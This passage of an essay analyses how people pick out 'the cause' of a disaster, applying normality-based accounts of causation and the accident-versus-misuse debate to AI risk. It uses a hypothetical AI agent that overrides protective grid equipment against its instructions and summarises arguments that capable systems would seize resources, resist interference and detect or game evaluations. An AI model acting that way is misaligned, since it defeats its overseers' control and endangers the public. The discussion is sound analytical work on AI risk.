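Professors and assistants both usually took pens, so frequency can't explain the difference. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a study by Roxborough and Cumby in which the assistants never took pens, though they were allowed to, and the professors always did, though they were not. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. The paper also cites a study of abortion and euthanasia in which participants with opposing moral views gave opposing answers about what the people involved had caused.

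### Ranking possible situations

To explain such results, Hitchcock and Knobe proposed in 2009 that people looking for a cause imagine how events could have gone differently, and that they more readily imagine something abnormal replaced by something normal than the reverse. People can easily imagine the professor leaving the pens alone, in which case the receptionist would have had one. The relevant norms include moral rules, company policies and the way a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. Hitchcock and Knobe thought this habit was useful because it draws attention to things that people should correct, which brings their theory close to the best-intervention account.

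The computer scientist Halpern and the philosopher Hitchcock turned the idea into a formal definition. They begin with equations for what would happen if someone changed each factor. In the usual example, a fire starts if and only if someone lights the match and oxygen is present. They then rank possible situations by how normal they are.

To show that a factor was a cause, one has to point to a possible situation in which the factor is different and the outcome does not happen. Halpern and Hitchcock call this situation a witness. They lay down two rules:

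1. A factor is a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as what actually happened.
2. The more normal a factor's best witness is, the better a cause the factor is.

Match and oxygen then come apart:

| Situation | Match lit? | Oxygen? | Fire? | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness for the match | No | Yes | No | At least as normal as what happened |
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
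| Witness for the oxygen | Yes | No | No | Less normal than what happened |

The match passes the first rule, but the oxygen fails it and so is not a cause at all, even though the fire depended on it just as much. In the laboratory that keeps oxygen out, a situation without oxygen is normal, so the oxygen becomes a cause. The second rule settles the pen case. Both people's acts have witnesses, but it is more normal for a professor to leave the pens alone than for an assistant to do so, which makes the professor's act the better cause.

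Halpern and Hitchcock argue that equations without a ranking can't account for people's judgments about causes. Suppose that an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. The man's bodyguard, who doesn't know this, has put in an antidote, and the man lives. Most people deny that the antidote caused his survival. But he lives if there is no poison *or* there is an antidote, just as a forest burns if lightning strikes *or* an arsonist drops a match. When both the lightning and the match occur, people accept both as causes of the fire. The two cases have the same equations, so something else must explain the different judgments.

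The ranking can explain them. The antidote's only witness is a situation with poison but no antidote. This situation is less normal than what happened in one respect, because people seldom poison coffee, and more normal in another, because they seldom add antidotes. Halpern and Hitchcock allow that two situations may not be comparable in how normal they are, and a witness that can't be compared with what happened doesn't satisfy the first rule.

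Their definition makes causes depend partly on norms, which many philosophers would count against it. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are the right place to look for objectivity, and that these are objective once someone has chosen suitable factors. In the grid case, two people could accept the same formula for the blackout and still disagree about its cause because they rank the alternatives differently.

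### When either factor would have been enough

In the pen story and the match example, the outcome needed both factors. Icard and colleagues studied cases in which either factor alone would have been enough. They recruited 480 people online for each of two experiments and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether a factor had caused an outcome.

One story in the first experiment concerned a motion detector. Billy and Suzy walk into a room at the same time and the detector goes off. In some versions it needs two people to set it off, and in others one is enough. Billy is either supposed to be there or has been told to stay away. The other stories involved a collapsing bridge, deleted computer data and a car that wouldn't start without a battery connection. The second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events, such as a high throw of the dice. These were the average ratings for the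 factor that was sometimes abnormal:

| What made it abnormal | Structure | Abnormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken rule | Both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| A broken rule | Either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Rarity | Both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Rarity | Either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Being abnormal raised a factor's rating when both factors were needed, as Hart and Honoré would expect, but lowered it when either was enough. The reversal was less than one point on the scale in both experiments, and Icard and colleagues excluded participants who misunderstood the story, 54 in the first experiment and 110 in the second. But the reversal appeared both when the abnormal factor broke a rule and when it was rare, and its size did not vary significantly from story to story.

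The reversal counts against the simpler explanation that people call the rule-breaker the cause because they blame him. Billy does something wrong in both versions of the motion-detector story, so blame should raise his rating in both. Icard and colleagues accept that blame or similar motives may also have some influence. In the battery story, where the outcome was good, breaking a rule raised the rating by less, perhaps because people don't like to credit wrongdoers with good results.

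### The strength measure

Icard and colleagues had predicted the reversal from a formula for how strongly people will regard a factor as a cause. They assumed that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and imagine normal ones more often. Let C be the factor under discussion and A the other factor. P(C) measures how normal C is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the probability of C if only frequency matters, and it is lower if C breaks a rule.

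Some of the time, in a proportion 1 − P(C), people imagine that C is absent. They keep everything else as it was and check whether the outcome disappears, which tests whether C was necessary. The rest of the time, in a proportion P(C), they imagine that C is present and let A vary. They then check whether the outcome still follows, which tests whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is the average result:

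strength(C) = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

If the outcome needs both factors, removing C always removes the outcome, so necessity is 1. Adding C produces the outcome only when A is there too, so sufficiency is P(A), provided that A and C are independent. Therefore

strength(C) = 1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C).

This falls as C becomes more common. If P(C) rises by 0.1, the second term takes away 0.1 and the third gives back only 0.1 × P(A), which is less unless A is certain. (Woodward writes at one point that the score rises, but this is a slip, since he gives the same formula and draws the correct conclusion from it.)

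If either factor is enough to produce the outcome, removing C changes nothing while A is present, so necessity is 0. Adding C always produces the outcome, so sufficiency is 1. Then strength(C) = P(C), which rises as C becomes more common.

The lit match and the dry leaves illustrate the first structure. Lit matches are rare, so people mostly imagine the forest without one, and then there is no fire. Dry leaves are common, so people mostly imagine them present, and there is usually still no fire because nobody has lit a match. The match therefore looks like the better cause. When a patient has two diseases that are each fatal, imagining either one away doesn't save the patient. The choice of cause then depends on how readily people think of each disease as present, and they think more readily of the common one.

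Woodward describes another explanation, which he credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, that people may treat the question as a diagnosis. A doctor who knows that one of two diseases produced a symptom, but not which, should guess the more common one. Participants seem to reason this way even when the story says that both diseases are present. When a fire needs both a match and leaves, people may instead ask what would explain there being no fire. A missing match is a more common reason than missing leaves, so they select the match. Both explanations fit the experiments so far. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people sample imagined alternatives, and they point out that the formula could be right even if people don't.

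The formula also contains P(A), so a factor's rating should depend on how normal the *other* factor is. This explains why the assistant's rating rose once the professor was free to take pens. Kominsky and colleagues found the same effect in 2015 with a game in which Alex wins if a coin comes up heads and his two dice add up to more than a set number. Participants rated the coin as less of a cause when the dice total had to exceed 11 than when it had to exceed 2, although the coin was fair in both versions. Gill, Kominsky, Knobe and Icard later tested 1,008 people and found support for the further prediction that breaking a norm raises a person's rating by more when the other person also breaks one.

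### Urns and colliding balls

The experiments described so far used written stories, most of them about people. In a 2020 experiment that Woodward describes, Gerstenberg and Icard used animations instead. Two balls roll towards a third, which may go through a gate if they hit it. Each rolling ball has a blocker in its way. One blocker usually stops its ball and the other usually lets its ball past. After watching, participants chose which of two sentences better described what happened: the third ball went through the gate because one rolling ball got past its blocker, or because the other did.

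Participants overwhelmingly named the ball that was usually blocked when both hits were needed, but they named the ball that usually got through when one hit was enough. This pattern does not depend on rule-breaking or blame, because the animation involves neither.

But the formula failed in one condition, where both hits were needed, both balls were blocked, and the third ball never reached the gate. Since one blocked ball is enough to keep the third ball out, the formula predicts that people will name the ball that is usually blocked. Instead they split evenly between the two balls, regardless of which one was usually blocked. Woodward suggests that they may have been looking for a way to bring about the same result again, in which case blocking either ball would be enough. This would explain the even split, but it assumes that participants had a different aim here from the one they seem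 to have when either hit is enough.

A year without a blackout has the same structure as the two blocked balls if the agent keeps to its instructions and the developer also runs its test. The blackout needs both M and H, so either action alone would prevent it. The formula rates the more usual action as the stronger cause, but the people who watched the balls showed no such preference. The formula is therefore a doubtful guide to how people would explain why a disaster did not happen.

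Quillien and Lucas (2023) looked at a structure with more than two factors. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. One urn has 1 coloured ball out of 20, another has 10 and the last has 19. She draws three coloured balls. Participants gave most credit to the draw from the urn with 10 coloured balls, even though the draw from the urn with 1 was by far the most surprising.

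According to Woodward, people first pick out the likeliest winning pair and then select the less likely draw within it, since both draws in the pair are needed. The likeliest pair is the middle urn and the fullest one, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, compared with less than 5% for each of the other pairs. Both steps are essential, because applying the formula of Icard and colleagues directly to each urn gives the fullest urn about 0.50 and the middle one 0.48, which is the wrong order. In another version, the player draws a black ball from the fullest urn and coloured balls from the other two. Both coloured draws were then needed to win, and participants gave most credit to the rarer one. So people tend to select the strangest event before a disaster if the disaster could not have happened without it, but not if a more ordinary combination of events would have been enough.

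Normality seems to make no difference when one factor produces the outcome before another can. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's arrives, her throw is the cause, however often either of them throws rocks. Woodward cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions in which frequency had no effect on such judgements. Similarly, if criminals had attacked the grid an hour after the agent blacked it out, the rarity and wickedness of their attack would not have made it a cause.

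### Scoring the blackout

Suppose the missing cut-off, N, is given and there is no criminal attack. The blackout then needs both M, the agent's forbidden override, and H, the hurried release without a test, so the case has the same structure as the match and the leaves. Suppose also that M and H are independent and, for now, that only frequency matters.

Consider an industry in which one agent in ten would break its instructions and nine releases in ten are hurried, so that P(M) = 0.1 and P(H) = 0.9. Then

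strength(M) = 1 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99

strength(H) = 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19.

The agent's conduct is the cause, by a wide margin. Now suppose that hurried releases become rare, with P(H) = 0.05, and that nothing else changes:

strength(M) = 1 − 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.905

strength(H) = 1 − 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.955.

Now the hurried release is the cause. The agent overrode the same equipment in both industries, and the same test would have caught it. The industries differ only in what other developers do. The two formulas share the term P(M)P(H), so the gap between the scores is the difference between the two frequencies, and the less common factor always gets the higher score.

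### Dangers that everyone accepts

This result is awkward for anyone who wants to learn from disasters. In the first industry, 9% of agents are both prone to break their instructions and released without a test, compared with 0.5% in the second. Hurried releases therefore do eighteen times as much damage in the first industry, yet they get their low score there. If every developer skipped the test, the score would fall to 0.1, and people would overlook a dangerous practice because everyone had adopted it.

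If skipping the test is normal, Halpern and Hitchcock's definition does not count H as even a weak cause of the blackout. The witness for H is a situation in which a developer does something unusual and runs the test, and that situation is less normal than what happened. A referee of their paper raised the general worry that a typical event could never count as a cause if its absence would be atypical. They answer that the equations still include such factors. An engineer who has the whole formula would find H in it, but a newspaper reader who is told only "the cause" would not learn about H.

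Similarly, taking the missing cut-off as given means treating it as completely normal. If we extend the formula to three factors, N has the lowest score of the three in the first industry, 0.09, even though the blackout would not have happened without it.

Leaving out normal factors has some justification. Lipton points out that people often omit a familiar cause because they assume that the listener already knows about it. Engineers who all know that releases go out untested may learn more from being told about the agent. But a practice that is normal within an industry can be unknown outside it, and the families of people who died in the blackout may have assumed that every agent was tested.

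### Moral and technical norms

Defenders of the account can reply that frequency is only one kind of normality. Summers notes that people who download pirated music break the law even if most people do it. He uses this point to answer the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, who objected that courts often name as a cause common conduct that fell short of a required standard. If ordinary people also respond to broken rules, as they do in the pen experiments, courts can do the same without abandoning common sense. On this view, a rule requiring the test would make H abnormal even if nine in ten developers ignored the rule.

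Norms of proper functioning help in the same way. *Absence and Abnormality* gives the example of an alarm clock that doesn't go off and makes its owner late. Alarm clocks ought to go off on time even if most of them are unreliable. Likewise, an agent that overrides protective equipment against its instructions is malfunctioning, no matter how many others do the same. An engineering standard for power grids could also make the missing cut-off abnormal.

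The reply works only to the extent that people distinguish the rule from the frequency. Summers cites research by Bear and Knobe suggesting that people combine the two into a single impression of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock mention schools that forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if it were wrong to do what most people don't. People can just as easily go from thinking that everyone skips a test to thinking that skipping it is acceptable.

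Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that a hurried release is 0.9 normal by frequency but only 0.05 normal by the rule, and people give the two equal weight. P(H) is then 0.475, H scores 0.57 and M scores 0.95, so the agent is still the cause. H would score higher than M only if the rule had more than 94% of the weight. The rule outweighed the frequency in Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story, but nobody has established how people combine the two in general.

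### Whose norms count

In a young industry it may be unclear what the norms are. The developer in the grid case skipped its usual test, so the release was abnormal by its own standards, but it was normal for the industry if competitors never test. Psychologists have asked whether causal judgements follow what is typical of the individual or of the group, but the grid inquiry would have to decide which comparison it *ought* to make. It could also consider the standards of older industries. Someone used to aircraft or medicines might regard any untested release as abnormal, while a software developer might not.

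Companies also write many of the norms themselves. If the developer had removed the test from its policy a month before the release, skipping it would have broken no policy. The skipped test would still seem just as much a cause of the blackout, which is a reason not to rely on company policy alone.

A norm is no use for choosing a cause if we must already know the cause to tell who broke it. Halpern and Hitchcock observe that their analysis of the pen story works because the department has a policy on who may take pens. A rule such as "don't cause problems" would not help, and neither would a duty not to cause blackouts. A duty to run a particular test before release avoids this problem, because an inspector can check whether the developer ran it without knowing anything about the blackout.

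Halpern and Hitchcock think that people can give reasons for or against a choice of norms, as a lawyer must when she argues that her client did not cause some harm. Part of that argument is factual, since investigators can count how many developers skipped the test that year and check whether any regulation required it. If most skipped it and no regulation required it, critics may still say that the developer broke a moral norm by putting an untested agent in charge of a city's electricity. The developer may answer that no such norm existed yet, and counting other companies' releases would not settle that disagreement.

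## Naming the AI system or its user as the cause

An inquiry could avoid arguing about what is normal for developers by naming the agent as the cause of the blackout. The agent's instructions forbade the override, and everyone involved accepts that norm. If criminals had attacked the grid instead, the inquiry could have named them just as easily. Either way, it would be naming the last step before the harm, whether that was a system that behaved in a way nobody wanted or a person who used one to do harm.

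### The case for the last step

Some good reasons for naming the agent as the cause don't depend on how close it was to the disaster. The hurried release and the competition behind it caused harm only through what the agent did. A reliable way to make agents obey would make hurried releases harmless at every company. The agent's conduct also distinguishes the disaster from ordinary business, since companies often rush software releases, and these seldom kill anyone.

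When criminals use an AI system, the reasons for naming them are similar. Many other people use the same system without hurting anyone, so the attackers' purpose distinguishes the attack from ordinary use. Attackers who want to black out a city will also look for another route if they find one closed, so repairing one weakness in the grid may prevent less than arresting them. Naming the attackers also fits the special place Hart and Honoré gave to voluntary acts.

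But the first reason also applies in reverse, because the agent's conduct depended just as much on the hurried release and the missing cut-off. The case for naming the agent is much stronger if no test or barrier could have stopped it.

### Disasters that somebody wanted

Writers on AI risk often call the two kinds of last step "accident" and "misuse". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asked them to stop dividing the risks this way. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) Other researchers defended the division in the comments under his post.

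One of them, Steven Byrnes, proposed a simple test. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, kills everyone, did the people who switched it on want that to happen? Byrnes expected Krueger to object that nobody has an intended disaster in mind. He answered that newcomers do. They assume that anyone worried about extinction must be thinking of villains, and he said they keep assuming it after he has told them 25 times that he means an unintended disaster. His distinction is partly meant to correct that assumption.

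Rob Bensinger extended the test from extinction to any sufficiently bad outcome, and asked whether the developers had intended it. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that they sought the outcome or only that they could predict it. The difference matters in the grid case, where a developer who skips the test, knowing that one agent in ten breaks its instructions, does not seek a blackout but can predict that one may happen. Krueger thought that a known side effect is not an accident.

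Byrnes later described a disaster that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse". Two countries at war each order an AGI to win, even if that means killing enemies and bystanders, and together the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because each system did what its generals wanted. He would not necessarily call it misuse either, because neither side has to be a "bad actor". He therefore agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse make a poor pair of categories, but he still distinguished systems that do what their designers specifically intended from systems that do what their designers never wanted.

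Krueger doubted that this division was much firmer, since it would be odd to say that the designers in the war had intended human extinction. He suggested treating intentions as incomplete specifications. On this view, the generals decided what they wanted done to the enemy but never decided what should happen if both systems succeeded. Byrnes accepted that such cases are unclear but regarded them as exceptions. He took the central case to be a power-seeking system that kills everyone, where the designers' wishes are clear.

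### The would-be dictator

Bensinger raised a harder case for anyone who sorts disasters by intention. Someone builds a powerful AI system to become dictator but cannot control it, and it causes a different disaster. Bensinger classed this as an accident despite the developer's terrible intentions, arguing that what you wanted from a system doesn't matter if you are completely unable to get it.

This is an argument about causal selection, although Bensinger left its second step unstated:

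1. If a developer cannot control the system, the outcome is the same whatever he wanted it for.
2. A factor that makes no difference to the outcome should not be selected as its cause.
3. So the would-be dictator's intention is not the cause, and his disaster belongs with those of well-meaning developers who lost control in the same way.

If the disaster is that everyone dies, the possibilities are these:

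| Developer's aim | Control works | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| To benefit people | People benefit | Everyone dies |
| To become dictator | Dictatorship | Everyone dies |

When control fails, changing the developer's aim would not change the outcome, so the aim is redundant in Mackie's terms. Restoring control would save lives under either developer. Bensinger's choice has a practical advantage too, because the research that might have prevented this disaster would also help a developer with good intentions.

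However, the table covers only what happens after somebody switches the system on. If this man built it only because he wanted to rule, and nobody else would have built one, then without his ambition everyone would have lived. His ambition was an earlier cause that worked through the decision to build, much as the rival's coming release worked through the skipped test. Bensinger's first step is therefore true once the system is running but may be false of the story as a whole. Bensinger in effect places the decision to build in the causal field, the background that is taken for granted. That suits an engineer trying to make the system controllable, but it would be a strange choice for an official deciding whether to let this man buy the computers.

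The argument also depends on the word "completely". If the system obeys an order to destroy the army and then refuses to stop, the dictator's aim affects who dies, and perhaps whether anyone does, so it is no longer redundant.

The case is more complicated if dictatorship also counts as a disaster. A running system then leads to disaster if either control fails or the developer wants to rule. Here both are true, so removing one alone would still leave a disaster. Bensinger could reply that only the loss of control actually led to disaster, since the system killed everyone before any dictatorship could begin, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle before Billy's arrived. That is a good reply about what caused these deaths, but a government that solved only the problem of control would have ended up with a dictatorship instead.

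### Would a careful developer have failed too?

Bensinger's argument removes the developer's motives from the list of candidates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a more sweeping argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which removes the developer's carefulness as well. It concerns systems far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, and has roughly four premises:

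1. Developers train these systems rather than designing them part by part, and training doesn't let them choose the aims that a system ends up with.
2. A system with aims of its own would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering.
3. If it were much more capable than people, it would succeed.
4. Developers could not learn from their mistakes, because nobody would survive the first serious one.

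If all four are true, the system kills everyone whether its developer is greedy or kind, hasty or careful.

In the grid formula, the blackout resulted from the agent's conduct (M), the hurried release (H) and the missing cut-off (N) together. If no test could have revealed the agent's aims, H becomes redundant and only M and N remain. If the agent could also have got around any cut-off, N becomes redundant too. M is then sufficient by itself, assuming the agent is running. Nobody could point to a neglected safeguard as the cause, because no safeguard would have worked.

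The grid agent was different, because the usual test would have caught it. For more capable systems, some evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. But the experts, who used evidence published before December 2025, also concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape everyone's control, so the third premise is about systems that did not yet exist.

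The first and fourth premises matter most to the claim about careful developers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that correcting the aims of systems too weak to defeat people is poor evidence that the same method will work on systems that could, because that difference in ability is the one that matters. How poor the evidence is depends on how much the methods carry over, and engineers cannot settle that by testing them on a dangerous system.

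Krueger noticed that Yudkowsky's earlier accounts of how disaster would come are full of races between developers and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. This is awkward because, if careful teams would fail too, disaster doesn't require cut corners. Yudkowsky could say that he includes them because they are likely. But the carelessness may be why readers find the stories convincing, and if so, the stories give little support to the claim that care would not help.

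Even if every premise is true, building the system remains a candidate cause alongside misalignment. "However careful" covers only developers who go ahead. A developer careful enough to refuse would not cause the disaster, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want governments to stop anyone from building such a system. Everyone's death therefore requires both that somebody builds the system and that it is misaligned. The more certain it is that any such system would be misaligned, the less misalignment distinguishes a world that ends from one that survives, leaving whether somebody built the system as the difference between them.

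The strength formula of Icard and colleagues gives the same result. Suppose that misalignment is certain and that only one capable company in twenty would build the system. Misalignment then has a causal strength of 1 − 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the decision to build has a strength of 1 − 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 = 1. On that account, the argument that no developer could have prevented misalignment is a reason to name the developer as the cause.

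### Whom the words excuse

Krueger objected to "accident" because he thought it excuses the people who research, develop and deploy AI. In his view, they should have known better, some of them almost certainly did, and good intentions would not absolve them. He also objected to "misuse", because it suggests that villains set out to destroy the world and succeeded. He thought that almost nobody wants this, but that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

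The skipped test in the grid case fits his description. The developer knowingly released an untested agent to keep its customers, though it did not want a blackout. Another commenter, Seb Farquhar, placed such negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse.

Byrnes replied that calling something an accident means only that nobody did it on purpose, and that people are blamed for accidents all the time. Everyone would blame a driver who closed his eyes on a dare and crashed into a shop, even though he crashed accidentally. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, President Carter set up a commission on the "accident", and the commission assigned plenty of blame in its report.

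Rohin Shah went further, saying that when a company sells a product that fails, he hears "accident" as an accusation. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Krueger's preferred word, "structural", suggests to Shah that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

Krueger thought this was a good point, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will expect developers to solve the problem by being more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers towards less caution. He had first objected that the word places too little blame on developers, whereas this objection is that it directs attention only to them. Both could be true of different listeners, but a new word that fixes one problem may make the other worse. For example, a legislator who hears "gross negligence" may punish one company and do nothing about the race between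 companies.

One commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Bensinger objected that researchers would look into their own minds, find nothing that felt reckless, and conclude that the warning was about somebody else. He said everyone would then argue about developers' psychology instead of the AI's properties. He also objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

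His objection is strongest if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because then a developer with a clear conscience is in as much danger as any other. It is weaker where a known safeguard would have worked, because whether a developer ran its test doesn't depend on what anyone felt. In the grid case, someone who looked only at the agent's properties would overlook a decision that could have kept the agent off the grid.

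Byrnes suspected that much of the disagreement was about connotations. He asked whether Krueger would still object if everyone replaced "accident" with a long phrase about incidents that the people who pressed "run" on the AGI code had not specifically wanted. Krueger said he would, partly because the phrase assumes there is something called "the AGI code", which rules out many ways things could go wrong. So they also had a factual disagreement about whether to expect disaster from one team's system or from something more spread out. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had made a related criticism in 2019, that the categories of accident and misuse both leave out how technology shapes the setting in which people act.

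### What readers make of "accident"

Road-safety campaigners have had the same argument for decades, with data that the commenters lacked. Girasek (1999), in *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, reports a telephone survey of 943 adults in the United States. About 83% associated the word with preventable events, only 26% thought that fate controls accidents, and 4% thought that people cause them on purpose. These answers support Byrnes's view. But 71% said that accidents cannot be predicted, which is close to the impression that Krueger wanted to avoid.

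Girasek (2023), in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?*, later reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. In every study, most people (56% to 89%) thought the events were preventable even though the researchers had called them accidents. In two of the studies, replacing "accident" with "injury" made no difference to how preventable people thought the events were. Girasek concluded that the campaign against the word is based more on conviction than on evidence. However, the two comparisons concern preventability, and people can agree that a crash was preventable while disagreeing about who was to blame.

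Experiments with traffic news come closer to the question of blame. In 2025 von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters*, randomly gave 1,537 people in Germany one of three versions of an invented article about a driver who kills a pedestrian:

- The **usual** version has the headline "Accident" (*Unfall*) and reports that a car hit a pedestrian, who was on the road for unknown reasons. The driver had "overlooked" him.
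- The **driver-focused** version has the headline "Collision" and reports that a driver hit a pedestrian. It keeps the unknown reasons and the claim that the driver overlooked him.
- The **context** version also explains that the man was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, that the street has no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often speed, and that five pedestrians have died in the city that year. It leaves out the claim that the driver overlooked him.

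Readers divided 100% of the responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and anything else. They also chose penalties, assuming a court had convicted the driver, and rated several remedies.

| | Usual | Driver-focused | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's responsibility | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Other responsibility | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
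| Would impose no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Would revoke the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support a "safe walking" campaign | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

The driver-focused wording moved about five points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. The experiment cannot show how much of this shift came from the word "accident", because von Schneidemesser and Caviola changed the grammar at the same time. They also left *Unfall* ("accident") in both revised articles, as part of the German words for the scene of the accident.

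The context version had larger effects on blame, and it also changed what readers meant by "other" causes. Among readers who named such a cause, about 65% of those who read the usual article mentioned things like bad weather or darkness, compared with 26% of those who read the context version. The context version's readers more often mentioned the road and its rules. The effects on remedies were smaller. Support for police checks rose by a statistically significant amount between the usual and context versions, but the rise in support for a safer street design could have been due to chance.

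The German experiment repeats a 2019 American one by Goddard and colleagues, with similar results. According to Hannigan's *Research* (Rutgers University, 2021), American readers were much less likely to blame the pedestrian when the article made the driver the subject of its sentences. When it added crash statistics and a description of the road, they shifted blame to the road and were more willing to support lower speed limits and new street designs.

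Nobody in these experiments read about AI, and the pedestrian has no obvious counterpart in the grid case. Still, the results suggest that Krueger was right to care about how people describe disasters, though the choice of noun is a small part of it. A newspaper that called the blackout an accident and reported that the developer had skipped its usual test would probably lead readers to blame the developer more than one that called it a disaster and didn't mention the skipped test.

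### How current classifications sort the causes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps much of the old division under new names. The first two of its three risk categories are malicious use and malfunctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises malicious use as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm, and malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside their intended parameters. Cyberattacks come under malicious use. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability and loss of control, where systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

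The third category, systemic risks, covers the effects of widespread AI use across society and the economy, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking. It does not cover competition between developers. The experts mention that rapid development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risks, but they list this among the difficulties of risk management. By these definitions, the grid blackout is a malfunction, and the hurried release is a reason nobody prevented it. The would-be dictator fits the first two categories, since he means to do harm and his system is out of control, so we would still need Bensinger's rule to place him.

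The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks into five areas by impact. The areas mix causes, such as misuse and crime, with kinds of damage, such as risks to critical systems, so a criminal attack on a power grid would seem to belong under both of these headings. The "structural" risks are slow changes in areas such as employment and education, and do not include Krueger's reckless race between developers. Catastrophic and existential risks include both loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities, which can give those capabilities to people who intend to use them. Anyone who counts disasters under these headings to learn whether AI systems or their users cause more of them would first have to re-sort the cases.

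## Naming competition and institutions as the cause

In the grid case, anyone who calls competition the cause of the blackout selects the rival's coming release, R, or the market behind it. Someone else might select an institution, such as the regulator that never required an independent cut-off. Both are structural causes, but they differ in that competition gives companies a reason to take risks and a weak institution fails to stop them.

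### The slope and the skier

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that policymakers should pay more attention to causes such as competition and institutions. They accept that the categories of accident and misuse have been useful, but they object that both tend to direct attention to the last step before the harm. People who look only at that step will also look for remedies there, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer, so there are more places to intervene.

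Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies depended on railways with interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how technology can do harm without malfunction or misuse, but doesn't prove that it did so in 1914.

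AI could change a situation in a similar way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. In the grid case, competition affected AI instead, by leading people to release an unsafe system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count both kinds of influence as structural.

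They also argue that labelling a disaster as misuse suggests changing a malicious person's motives or access, while labelling it as an accident suggests making an engineer more careful. In many situations, they say, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

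Some invented numbers show when this is right. Suppose that twenty skiers cross a steep slope every day, and that each has an independent 10% chance of setting off an avalanche. The daily chance of an avalanche is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If one skier stays at home, the overall probability falls only to 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. If the slope were gentle enough for each skier's chance to be 1%, it would fall to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

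If one skier liked to jump on loose snow and the other nineteen were nearly harmless, though, keeping him at home would remove most of the danger. Similarly, competition matters more than any one AI developer if many developers are willing to take the same risks, and less if one reckless company is far ahead of the others.

The slope explains why avalanches are common in this place, but it takes the skier to explain why one fell at three o'clock on Tuesday. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are writing about risk in general, and they offer the structural view as an addition to the other two. An inquiry into a particular avalanche could therefore name the skier as the cause without contradicting them.

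### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that commentators first blamed the poor vision of self-driving cars. That explanation puts the cause at the last step before the crash and suggests better engineering as the remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe rejected it because later investigation showed that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that braking off. In their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving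 unit.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its own investigation nine months after they wrote. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the car's radar detected Herzberg, but the software took her for a vehicle.
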